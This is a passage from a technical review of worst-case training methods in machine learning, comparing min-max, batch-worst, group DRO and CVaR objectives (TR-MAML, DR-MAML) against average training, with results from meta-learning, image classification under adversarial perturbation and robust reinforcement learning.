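| 50 | 0.39 | 39 | 0.158 | 0.37 |
| 69 or more (same as min-max) | 0.5 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A batch of 25 tasks gives about half of the full min-max solution's reduction in worst loss, with less than a fifth of its increase in average loss. With batches of 69 or more tasks, training reaches the full min-max solution, even though the loop still uses only one batch at a time.

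That threshold is about $0.69/\pi$ for a conflicting task of frequency $\pi$, when $\pi$ is small. A task that makes up one in a thousand problems needs a batch of 693 before batch-worst training gives the min-max solution, while a task that makes up a fifth of them needs a batch of only four. Small batches therefore weaken the effect of min-max training most for the rarest tasks, which prompt the complaint about over-conservatism.

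Taking the worst task in each batch also limits the damage from irreducible loss. The extra loss of 5 on the rare task moved the min-max solution to $w = 1$, but the solution for a batch of 25 stays at $w = 0.22$. It stays there because the rare task was already the worst in every batch that contained it, and a larger loss does not make it appear more often. The average loss is about 0.105, compared with 1.04 under min-max training.

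Batch-worst training thus implements the worst-case principle but also accidentally softens it. How much it softens it depends on the batch size, which people usually choose for memory or speed. In the hundred-task example, someone who moves to a larger graphics card and doubles the batch from 25 to 50 would nearly triple the average loss without meaning to be more cautious. Researchers who report batch-worst results therefore have to report the batch size as part of the objective.

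### The same quantity in finance and optimisation theory

Finance researchers had already studied this kind of expectation as a measure of risk. Cherny and Madan (2009), in *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*, rated investments by whether their expected cash flow stays positive under "stressed sampling", which exaggerates the probability of bad outcomes. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* (2023) describes one of their measures, MINVAR, as the expected minimum of several independent draws, with the sign reversed. The smallest cash flow is the worst, just as the largest loss is the worst in a batch, so MINVAR is the counterpart of the expected batch maximum. More draws mean more stress, so the number of draws is an explicit measure of caution, and an investment that passes with more draws gets a higher rating.

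Sun and Yao (2017), in *On coherency and other properties of MAXVAR*, work with losses, so the worst draw is the largest. They prove that the expected maximum of $n$ draws is at most $n$ times the mean absolute loss, the same cap that limits amplification to $B$. They also show that the expected maximum is a continuous mixture of CVaRs with different tail shares. The weights $B u^{B-1}$ imply that the average tail share is $2/(B+1)$, or about 8 per cent for a batch of 25.

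Sun and Yao also give an explicit formula for the measure's risk envelope, the set of reweighted distributions over which the worst expected loss equals the expected maximum loss in a batch. Training on the worst task in each batch is therefore a form of DRO with an uncertainty set much smaller than the whole simplex. It solves this milder problem exactly and also approximates the solution to the min-max problem.

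In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove that when a training loop applies a DRO objective to random batches, the objective's average over batches is never larger than its value on all the data. When the objective is the maximum, this holds because the worst task in a batch cannot be worse than the worst task overall.

The batch objective's shortfall depends on how the losses are distributed. Levy and colleagues prove that it shrinks in proportion to $1/B$ if the loss rises with rank at a limited rate, without jumps, even when the adversary may use the whole simplex. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum of 25 draws is 0.96, close to the true maximum of 1. The hundred-task example, however, has a jump at the 99th percentile. At the average-training solution, the expected maximum of a batch of 25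 is 0.22, while the true maximum is 0.98.

When the losses rise smoothly and are convex in the parameters, Levy and colleagues show that training on random batches can approximately minimise the maximum loss with a number of gradient evaluations that does not depend on the number of examples. In their experiments on handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet photographs, the error from using batches was negligible with batches as small as 10. Those experiments limited how much the adversary could reweight the data, so they don't show that ten draws are enough to find one rare task.

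### Which procedure the TR-MAML baseline used

The published TR-MAML algorithm samples tasks uniformly, uses all the sampled tasks, and keeps task weights from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues write that approaches like TR-MAML "sample the worst task in a batch" and train on it, but that describes batch-worst training.

The difference affects their objection that the worst case almost never happens. A loop that took the worst task from batches drawn at natural frequencies would hardly ever encounter such a case, and could not amplify it by more than a factor of $B$. The objection is stronger against the algorithm that Collins and colleagues published, which samples every task on the list equally often, however rare the task is in practice, and can keep increasing its weight.

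The mistake does not seem to have affected the main comparison. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues correctly name the robust stochastic mirror-prox method, on which Collins and colleagues based their weight updates, and report using TR-MAML's public code for the sine curves. All but one of their average and worst results for TR-MAML on sine curves and Omniglot also match those of Collins and colleagues exactly, including the margins of error. The exception is the worst error for five-example sine curves, which Wang and colleagues give as 2.28 and Collins and colleagues as 2.82. This looks like two transposed digits, since the margin is 0.35 in both papers. The lower figure makes TR-MAML appear better on the worst task than Collins and colleagues found.

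The baseline is less clear in two further experiments by Wang and colleagues, one on random curves from a Gaussian process and one on a simulated robot that navigates to a goal. The tasks come from continuous ranges, and the descriptions mention only worst-case training, without any bins or weights, so the results could come from either procedure.

On the sine curves, both procedures would emphasise the hard tasks, which are the five of the 100 training tasks with large amplitudes. A batch of 25 tasks drawn uniformly contains at least one of them 72 per cent of the time. This rises to 92 per cent with the batch of 50 that Wang and colleagues used for five-example curves.

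### Discarded tasks and noisy gradients

Batch-worst training adapts to $B$ tasks but learns from only one. In a batch of 25, the other 24 are used only for comparison. The loop can skip the compute-intensive differentiation through the adaptation step for the tasks it discards, but it still loses the information in them.

Discarding the rest of the batch makes the gradients noisy. At the solution for $B = 25$ in the hundred-task example, about 22 per cent of steps train on the rare task and push $w$ up, while the rest train on a common task and push $w$ down less strongly. The standard deviation of the gradient is 0.83, about 21 times the 0.04 that average training has at its own solution with the same batch size. A larger batch doesn't help, since the update still comes from a single task, and at $B = 50$ the standard deviation rises to 0.98. Levy and colleagues prove that when training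 uses a fixed share of the worst examples in a batch, the variance of the gradient falls in proportion to the number of examples kept, but batch-worst training always keeps only one.

Noise may explain a result that Wang and colleagues report for their method, which keeps only the worst tasks in each batch, as a fixed share of the batch. On *mini*-ImageNet, a small image-classification benchmark, they used batches of four tasks, and performance dropped sharply on every measure when the share kept fell below about half. They suggest that updates based on so few tasks are unstable, and that small batches give poor estimates of where the tail of worst tasks begins. Their printed regression code rounds the number of kept tasks down. If the image version does the same, a share between 25 and 50 per cent keeps one task out of four, which is batch-worst training with an amplification of at most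 four. With a cap that low, the drop is unlikely to have been caused by a rare task dominating training.

Removing the softening can also add noise. Levy and colleagues built an estimator that usually draws a small batch and occasionally a much larger one, then scales up the correction from the larger batch. On average it gives the gradient of a large batch, but the number of samples it needs grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size. In their experiments, it performed worse than ordinary batches with a well-chosen size and learning rate because of its extra variance.

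Persistent weights also make training noisy when the loop samples tasks uniformly. Near the min-max solution of the hundred-task example, the rare task has half the weight but appears in only a quarter of TR-MAML's batches of 25. Three out of four steps therefore move the learner towards the common tasks, and the other moves it back about three times as far.

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) compares ways of using such weights when the data falls into known groups. A loop can draw a uniform batch and multiply each example's loss by its group's weight. It can pick one group at random according to the weights and draw the whole batch from it. It can also divide every batch among the groups in proportion to their weights, which in the hundred-task example would give the rare task 12 or 13 of the 25 places.

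Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that drawing each batch from one group adds noise that does not shrink as the batch grows, because one group's gradient differs from the weighted average across all groups. Batch-worst training has the same weakness, since each update comes from a single task. Dividing each batch among the groups leaves only the noise from variation within groups, which shrinks as the batch grows. On handwritten digits with one digit made rare, the team measured about 100 times less sampling variance with divided batches than with single-group batches.

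Divided batches also gave better learners. On photographs of faces grouped by sex and hair colour, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 64 per cent with divided batches, 34 per cent with the better of two versions that draw from one group, and 28 per cent with reweighted losses. Average accuracy across groups was also highest with divided batches, at 76 per cent. The sampling scheme explains only part of this difference, because the runs used private training, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. The limit can undo the extra weight that reweighting gives to a small group.

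Dividing a batch requires group labels and several problems from the same task, so it works for alphabets but not for a continuous task space that hasn't been split into bins. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues name meta-learning as a future application.

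## What worst-case training has cost in experiments

In the hundred-task example, min-max training multiplied the average loss by 25. Researchers have mostly measured far smaller declines in average performance, and in some tests the worst-case learner also does better on average. The results depend heavily on the mix of tasks in the test, because a learner that looks over-conservative on the training mix can look sensible on another.

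### Sine curves

The sine-curve test by Collins and colleagues isolates the adversary's effect well because MAML and TR-MAML used the same amplitude sampling and differed only in how they weighted the losses. Both trained on the same 95 easy and 5 hard tasks and were tested on all 490 amplitude bins, most of which were absent from training.

| Examples per curve | Learner | Mean error | Worst error |
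|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | MAML | 1.02 ± 0.10 | 3.89 ± 0.83 |
| 5 | TR-MAML | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 2.82 ± 0.35 |
| 10 | MAML | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 2.57 ± 0.70 |
| 10 | TR-MAML | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.43 |

With five examples, TR-MAML's mean error was 7 per cent higher than MAML's, and its worst error was 28 per cent lower. With ten examples, its mean error was 17 per cent higher and its worst error 35 per cent lower. Each figure comes from only three runs. If the runs are independent, the falls in worst error are slightly larger than their combined margin of error, but the rises in mean error are within theirs.

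These means were measured on a different mix of tasks from the one used in training. Curves with amplitudes above 1.05 made up 5 per cent of the training tasks but 81 per cent of the test tasks, so the test gave much more weight to the larger curves, as TR-MAML's adversary does. Collins and colleagues note that TR-MAML performed worse than MAML on average on the training tasks, and nearly matched it only after the mix changed. The small rise in mean error on the test mix therefore probably understates the rise on the training mix.

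### A loss on familiar alphabets and a gain on new ones

The Omniglot results include accuracy on the training mix, so they directly show how much accuracy worst-case training loses there. Collins and colleagues trained on 25 alphabets and tested on those and on 20 new ones. The table gives MAML's accuracy in per cent, then TR-MAML's. The second column weights each training alphabet by how often MAML sampled it, and the last two columns weight all alphabets equally.

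| Characters per problem, examples of each | Training alphabets, by frequency | Worst training alphabet | Training alphabets, equal weights | New alphabets, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 98.4 → 97.4 | 82.4 → 95.0 | 96.6 → 97.5 | 93.5 → 93.1 |
| 10, 1 | 98.5 → 95.6 | 54.5 → 89.5 | – | 85.9 → 83.6 |
| 10, 5 | 99.1 → 98.5 | 70.1 → 96.2 | 95.0 → 98.6 | 92.1 → 93.8 |
| 20, 1 | 99.2 → 92.2 | 33.9 → 82.4 | 76.5 → 90.0 | 67.6 → 74.3 |
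| 20, 5 | 99.7 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 94.6 | 86.4 → 98.0 | 80.0 → 87.6 |

TR-MAML was less accurate than MAML on the frequency-weighted mix in every setting. The gap was largest with 20 characters and one example of each, where MAML scored 99.2 per cent and TR-MAML 92.2 per cent. TR-MAML therefore made nearly ten times as many errors (7.8 per cent against 0.8 per cent). Anyone who expects alphabets to keep appearing in the training proportions would have good reason to call this over-conservative, even though TR-MAML raised accuracy on the worst alphabet by 48.5 points.

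On new alphabets, the same TR-MAML learner was better on average, with 74.3 per cent against 67.6. It also had the higher mean in both settings with five examples and at least ten characters. But with one example, the two means were about equal for five characters, and TR-MAML was 2.3 points worse for ten, a difference larger than the margins of error.

A change in how the alphabets are weighted explains much of the reversal. The 99.2 per cent figure gives most weight to the largest alphabets, while the figures for new alphabets weight each alphabet equally. Weighting the training alphabets equally, without changing the learner or the alphabets, turns TR-MAML's 7.0-point deficit in the 20-character, one-example setting into a 13.5-point lead. Accuracy changes linearly as the weights move from the training frequencies to equal weights, so the learners tie 34 per cent of the way along. With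 five examples of each character, they tie only 9 per cent of the way along.

Overfitting to frequent tasks is another likely cause. MAML scored 99.2 per cent on the large alphabets, so it had little left to learn from them, but most of its training problems still came from them. Further training could fit the initialisation to details of those scripts that don't help with others. MAML scored 33.9 per cent on its worst training alphabet, below the 49.7 per cent on its worst new one, so that training alphabet gained no visible benefit from being in the training set. TR-MAML spread its training over all 25 alphabets and scored 58.4 per cent on its worst new alphabet.

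It is harder to say how much of this benefit came from the adversary, because TR-MAML's equal sampling of alphabets might have produced much of it on its own. Collins and colleagues did not report average training with equal sampling, which would help separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues later added a third learner that averages over the worst share of tasks, but it doesn't separate them either.

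### Models that fit all their training data

The best-known results outside meta-learning come from group DRO, which minimises the largest average loss over known groups of data. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* on data where a misleading clue usually gives the right answer:

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. Waterbirds mostly appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
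- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, which the model sorts by hair colour. Blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model judges whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs contain one although the second sentence follows from the first.

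The smallest groups make up 0.7 to 1.2 per cent of the data, close to the rare task's share in the hundred-task example. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, first for average training and then for group DRO.

| Data and regularisation | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 → 97.4 | 60.0 → 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 → 96.6 | 21.3 → 84.6 |
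| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 → 93.2 | 6.7 → 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 → 94.7 | 41.1 → 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 → 93.5 | 37.8 → 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 → 91.8 | 25.0 → 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 → 82.0 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 → 81.4 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference to the worst group in CelebA and almost none in MultiNLI. Both group DRO and average-loss training had fitted nearly all the training data, even in the worst group. The choice between minimizing the average loss and the maximum then hardly matters, as with a learner that can solve every task, because the losses and their gradients are close to zero in every group. Giving one group more weight therefore barely changes the model.

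The errors then appear only on new data. A large network can memorise 56 photographs of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise other waterbirds on land. Its training loss on that group is then zero, so the adversary does not give the group extra weight. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent even with standard settings. Many models can fit the training images perfectly, and the adversary may have influenced which one training reached by reweighting the groups before their losses fell to zero.

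Regularisation, meaning any technique that restrains how closely a model fits its training data, lets the adversary affect training again. Sagawa and colleagues raised a penalty on large parameters to 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. They also tried stopping training early. The model could then no longer fit every group fully, so improving its fit to one group could worsen its fit to another. On CelebA with the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst group's training images was 40.4 per cent with training on the average loss and 93.4 per cent with group DRO. The penalty also kept training and test accuracy closer together, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new photographs.

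On Waterbirds, regularising average training, which has no adversary, cut its worst-group accuracy from 60.0 per cent to 21.3 with the strong penalty and 6.7 with early stopping. Comparing the two methods at the same setting therefore overstates group DRO's advantage. Comparing each method's best worst-group result instead gives group DRO gains of 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, roughly the 10 to 40 points that Sagawa and colleagues report overall. Early stopping helped the language model used for MultiNLI, but a stronger penalty didn't.

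Losing a few points of average accuracy can still mean many more errors. On CelebA, average accuracy was 3.0 points lower with early-stopped group DRO than with standard average training. If blond men were the worst group under average training, and were as rare in the test set as in training, then in every thousand photographs group DRO avoids four or five errors on blond men and makes about 34 more on everyone else. Seven to nine new errors for each one avoided may be acceptable if the alternative is to misclassify more than half of one group.

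The adversary may have more effect on few-shot learners than it had on the CelebA models with standard settings. In the 20-character, one-example test, TR-MAML's mean training accuracy was 90.0 per cent, so its losses were well above zero. If a larger model solved nearly every training problem, the adversary could neither harm nor help it much, as with those CelebA models.

### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

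DRO can also have no effect when the model makes many errors. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied an adversary that reweights individual examples instead of groups, with a limit on how far the reweighted data may differ from the original. They proved that training against this adversary gives a classifier fitted exactly to the original training distribution, although they had expected one that copes with changed data. They trace this to the losses used for classification and to an uncertainty set that is too wide.

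When a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong answer has a loss of 1, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Suppose the adversary may multiply an example's weight by at most ten. If a classifier gets 4 per cent of examples wrong, the adversary can make those examples 40 per cent of the weighted data, and if it gets 5 per cent wrong, the adversary can make them 50 per cent. The worst-case error is therefore ten times the ordinary error, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. Other limits on reweighting work similarly, because the adversary can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones, and how much it can move depends only on how many answers are wrong.

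Grouping the data removes this link. With ten groups of equal size, two classifiers might each get 5 per cent of examples wrong, one spreading its errors evenly across the groups and the other making them all in a single group. An adversary that reweights examples up to tenfold gives both a worst-case error of 50 per cent. An adversary that can only choose between groups gives the even classifier 5 per cent and the uneven one 50 per cent. Sagawa and colleagues credit Hu and colleagues as a source of the grouped setting they use.

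The classifier is the same one that ordinary training produces, so it performs no better or worse. Hu and colleagues call this outcome too pessimistic, but it isn't over-conservative in the sense of giving up common tasks for rare ones. The result also depends on the loss, because moving weight to the largest errors can change the solution when the loss measures how wrong an answer is. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) reports that DRO often improved performance on real tasks, including recognising fine-grained categories and generalising to subpopulations that nobody had labelled. The paper also shows in theory that learning a robust model sometimes needs more data, because its error falls more slowly as the number of examples grows.

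### Image classifiers under attack

Adversarial training of image classifiers has a better-documented cost. Its adversary changes the images instead of the task weights, and the training objective is

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(w;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\ell$ the loss and $\delta$ a change no larger than $\epsilon$. In a common setting, the adversary may alter each colour value of a pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, which people barely notice. The objective averages over images but takes the worst case over changes to each one. Clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy means accuracy under attack. Such changes almost never arise by chance, so the adversary trains the model on inputs whose natural frequency is close to zero.

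Early results showed a large loss of accuracy on unaltered ("clean") data. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports that a 2020 version of TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, reached 84.3 per cent clean accuracy and 55.2 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The same type of network reaches 96.0 per cent clean accuracy with ordinary training, so TRADES made nearly four times as many errors on unaltered photographs.

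Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the cost for 186 robust classifiers published between 2018 and 2024. The comparison that best isolates adversarial training sets each robust model against an ordinary one with the same or a closely related architecture. The mean loss of clean accuracy was then:

- 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the 8-step attack;
- 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with a weaker attack that limits the total change to an image;
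- 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes;
- 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with changes of up to 4 steps.

Comparing only identical architectures narrows the range of performance drops from 3.5–17.5 points to 4.0–14.0 points. The drop depends heavily on the difficulty of the classification problem and the strength of the attack, so any single figure is misleading.

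Worst-case training now sacrifices less clean accuracy than it once did. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has 93.6 per cent clean and 75.3 per cent robust accuracy. Both figures are much higher than those for TRADES, so the earlier models had not reached the best achievable trade-off. But the newer network is also much larger, and larger networks can fit ordinary and attacked images together more easily. The newer network's clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below the 99.5 per cent of the best ordinary model. The smallest gap to that model under the 8-step attack is 4.3 points, for a hybrid of a robust classifier and an ordinary one.

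Part of the remaining drop in accuracy comes from the training method. With a different loss function but the same architecture, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* improved on TRADES on CIFAR-100 by 2.5 points in clean accuracy and 1.1 points in robust accuracy, so TRADES had not reached the best trade-off possible for that network. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also reports a higher mean of clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than nine earlier methods designed for this trade-off.

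The remaining loss of clean accuracy depends on how much robustness people ask for. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) varied a setting that controls this tradeoff on CIFAR-10 and found that raising it lowered clean accuracy and increased robust accuracy. At low values, the model lost almost no clean accuracy compared with ordinary training but was much less robust than at high values, so softened adversarial training can avoid most of the loss only by giving up some protection.

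### Robust reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a learner chooses actions to maximize its total reward, called its return. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Robust methods look for a policy with a high return in the worst environment from an uncertainty set, which might include environments where gravity, friction or a robot's motors differ from those in the simulator.

The largest recent comparison is the benchmark in *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). It tests 14 robust and six standard algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control, under 220 changed conditions grouped into four levels of severity. For simulated walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity by 0.9 or 1.1 and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4. A score of 0 usually corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert or other strong reference policy.

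Robust methods scored higher on average at every severity level, by 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the most severe. None of the 220 conditions is the normal environment, so the lead does not measure how much robust training lowers scores there. Still, methods that scored much lower under normal conditions would probably do poorly under mild changes too, where the robust methods' lead was largest.

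Much of the lead comes from the algorithms on which the robust methods build. Chen and colleagues also compared robust methods with their own base algorithms, which gives a fairer estimate:

| Kind of robust method | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the mean of all standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Online, changes the learning rule or inputs | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
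| Offline, changes the learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, generates future outcomes | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |
| Offline, alters or adds data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |

Online methods learn by acting in an environment, while offline methods learn from a fixed set of recordings. The methods that generate future outcomes lead standard algorithms by 9.8 points but lead their own base algorithms by 2.5, and the interval for the smaller lead includes zero. Training time also complicates the comparison in the second row. Two of its three methods train against an adversary that alters what the learner observes, and they had about 5 million training steps, while their base algorithm had 2 million.

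The benchmark also counts methods as "robust" that don't use min-max training. Domain randomisation, for example, draws physical conditions at random in each episode and trains on the average, with no adversary. One version of it was the best online method under changed dynamics and delayed actions, while a method with an adversary was best under disturbed observations and actions. Training on varied conditions can therefore bring much of the benefit without searching for the worst one.

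Neither approach protects against everything. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method and the strongest offline method on two tasks under several combined disturbances, and both methods fell below half their normal scores. A learner can become more cautious about the changes in its uncertainty set and still fail under a combination that the set leaves out.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports returns under normal and changed income distributions in a small economic simulation. In each period, a person receives an uncertain income of 1 to 5 and decides how much to save. The mean income is 3.8 under the normal distribution and 2.4 under the changed one. The robust planners assume that an adversary shifts some probability towards low incomes, with a penalty that limits the shift. The returns are negative because of the form of the utility function,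 so values closer to zero are better.

| Planner | Return, normal income | Return, changed income |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −4.941 | −8.694 |
| Moderately robust | −4.942 | −8.672 |
| Highly robust | −4.948 | −8.486 |
| Knows the changed distribution | −5.465 | −7.606 |

The highly robust planner loses 0.007 under normal income and gains 0.208 under the changed one. Planning for the changed distribution gains 1.088 under that distribution but loses 0.524 under normal income, about 75 times as much as the highly robust planner loses. Rawat also describes policies for walking robots that were trained against an adversary applying forces to the robots. These robots kept a lower centre of gravity and had wider stability margins. This behaviour is conservative, but it is over-conservative only if it makes the robot lose much speed or reward on ordinary ground.

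### Which costs the objective forces

These experiments use different measures, but the size of the change that would justify the cost is comparable across them. Let the price be what the worst-case learner loses on the usual mix, and the gain what it wins on a harder one. If a share $s$ of the test comes from the harder mix, the two learners tie when $(1-s) \times \text{price} = s \times \text{gain}$, so

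$$s = \frac{\text{price}}{\text{price} + \text{gain}}.$$

| Experiment | Harder mix | Price | Gain | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 characters, 1 example | All training alphabets equally common | 7.0 points | 13.5 points | 34% |
| Omniglot, 20 characters, 5 examples | All training alphabets equally common | 1.2 points | 11.6 points | 9% |
| CelebA, early-stopped group DRO against standard average training | Only average training's worst group | 3.0 points | at least 47.2 points | at most 6% |
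| MultiNLI, both with early stopping | Only average training's worst group | 1.4 points | at least 11.7 points | at most 11% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust model against best ordinary model | Only attacked images | 5.9 points | up to 75.3 points | at least 7% |
| Savings, highly robust planner | Changed income | 0.007 | 0.208 | 3% |

The CIFAR-10 row is calculated as if the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. If it gets some right, the gain is smaller and the break-even share is higher. A low break-even share doesn't mean that the change is likely. If only one image in ten thousand is attacked, the robust CIFAR-10 model makes more errors overall, but the system's owner may still prefer it if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

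On Omniglot, TR-MAML's worst-case training lowers average performance when alphabets are weighted by their training frequencies, but raises it when the training alphabets are weighted equally and, in three of the five settings, on new alphabets. Calling TR-MAML over-conservative here therefore assumes that the training frequencies will hold.

Poor optimisation accounts for other drops in accuracy. The image classifiers that improved in both clean and robust accuracy are direct evidence of this, and the Waterbirds results also suggest it. With the strong penalty, group DRO had a higher average accuracy than average training even on the training images, at 99.1 per cent against 97.6. Average training would have at least matched group DRO there if it had minimised average error as well as the model allowed. Some of the difference may instead arise because training minimises a loss plus a penalty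 rather than the error rate. Some of TR-MAML's 7-point drop on Omniglot might also disappear with longer training, because equal sampling gives the large alphabets fewer steps, but Collins and colleagues did not test this.

A loss is due to the objective itself only if it remains after good training, on the mix for which the loss was defined. The savings example comes closest to isolating such a loss, because Rawat computed the standard and robust plans by dynamic programming on a known model instead of learning them from samples. The objective makes the highly robust planner lose 0.007, which is hardly noticeable. Most of the loss comes from moving from that plan to the one designed for the changed income, which loses a further 0.517 if incomes don't fall but gains another 0.880 if they do.

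## Averaging over the worst share of tasks

In the hundred-task example, most of the increase in average loss came from the last stretch towards the min-max solution. An objective less strict than the maximum can therefore give some protection with a much smaller increase in average loss. One such objective is CVaR, the mean loss over a chosen share of the tasks, taken from those with the highest loss. Minimising CVaR is the same as average training when the share is 100 per cent, and becomes min-max training as the share approaches zero.

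### The quantile, the tail mean and the cap on amplification

Let $\ell$ be the loss, after adaptation, on a task drawn at its natural frequency, and let $t$ be the tail share. The loss quantile, which finance calls value-at-risk, is the level that separates the worst share $t$ of tasks from the rest:

$$q_t = \min\{z : \Pr(\ell \le z) \ge 1 - t\}.$$

$\text{CVaR}_t$ averages the losses in that share. When several tasks tie at the quantile, the average includes only enough of them to fill the share. For the average-trained learner at $w = 0.01$, the worst tenth of the hundred tasks is the rare task and any nine of the common ones, so the CVaR is $(0.9801 + 9 \times 0.0001)/10$, or about 0.098.

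*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), like the work of Wang and colleagues, uses a CVaR subscript of 0.9 for the hardest 10 per cent of tasks, while other researchers use 0.1. All the percentages below refer to the share of tasks in the tail.

A learner cannot easily minimise the tail mean directly, because the set of tail tasks changes whenever the parameters do. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this difficulty in 2000 with the formula

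$$\text{CVaR}_t(w) = \min_{\xi}\Big\{\xi + \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \xi,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Raising $\xi$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times $\Pr(\ell > \xi)/t$. These changes cancel when a share $t$ of tasks has a loss above $\xi$, so the best $\xi$ is the quantile. The expression then equals the tail tasks' mean loss, because it adds their average excess over the quantile to the quantile itself. Training can therefore minimise over $w$ and $\xi$ together, and the joint problem is convex if the losses are convex in $w$.

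CVaR can also be written as a game with an adversary:

$$\text{CVaR}_t(w) = \max_{p}\sum_i p_i F_i(w) \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le p_i \le \frac{\pi_i}{t}, \quad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

The adversary can give each task a weight of at most its true frequency divided by the tail share $t$. It gives the worst task as much weight as this limit allows, then the next worst, until no weight is left. With a tail share of 10 per cent, a task can count for up to ten times its true frequency, and with a share of 50 per cent, up to twice.

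In the hundred-task example, averaging over the worst 10 per cent of tasks gives the rare task a weight of 0.1. The learner then minimises $0.9w^2 + 0.1(1-w)^2$, which gives $w = 0.1$. Min-max training gives the rare task a weight of 0.5, which the cap allows only when the share is 2 per cent or less.

| Tail share | Cap on amplification | Solution $w$ | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
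| 100% (average training) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.2 | 0.046 | 0.64 |
| 2% or less (same as min-max) | 50 or more | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cap also limits the influence of irreducible loss. With a 10 per cent share, the rare task already has its maximum weight of 0.1, so an extra loss of 5 on it leaves the solution at 0.1. The average loss is then 0.068, compared with 1.04 under min-max training. Batch-worst training has a similar cap, set by the batch size.

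Tail averaging gives no weight to easy tasks whose loss is below the quantile. The loss on such a task can therefore rise to the quantile before training starts to reduce it.

### DR-MAML's two stages

Wang and colleagues applied this objective to MAML under the name DR-MAML. Each update has two stages:

1. Draw a batch of tasks, adapt to each one as MAML does, measure the losses afterwards, and estimate the quantile from them.
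2. Discard the tasks below the estimated quantile and move the starting parameters downhill on the losses of the others.

With a batch of 50 sine curves and a share of 30 per cent, the loop adapts to all 50 and learns from the 15 with the highest losses. The estimated quantile replaces $\xi$, so the loop only has to sort the losses, and the method works with other meta-learners as well as MAML. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025), for example, uses the same objective for learners that model dynamical systems from data.

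Wang and colleagues prove that the tail loss falls at every step until it reaches at least a local optimum, if the quantile estimate is accurate enough. They also assume that the losses are bounded and that their distribution has no jumps. The second assumption fails in the hundred-task example, as it does for any short list of tasks. They acknowledge that their theory covers only some meta-learning problems.

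They also bound the effect of an error in the estimated quantile. If the estimate is off by at most $\delta$, the training objective exceeds the true CVaR by less than $\delta(1+t)/t$. The multiplier $(1+t)/t$ is 3 when the share $t$ is 50 per cent, 11 at 10 per cent and 101 at 1 per cent, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the objective approaches the worst case.

### DR-MAML against MAML and TR-MAML

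Wang and colleagues trained DR-MAML on the sine curves with a tail share of 30 per cent. The table compares it with TR-MAML, using Collins and colleagues' published worst error for five examples.

| Examples per curve | Learner | Mean error | Worst error | Mean over worst 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | TR-MAML | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 2.82 ± 0.35 | 1.79 ± 0.06 |
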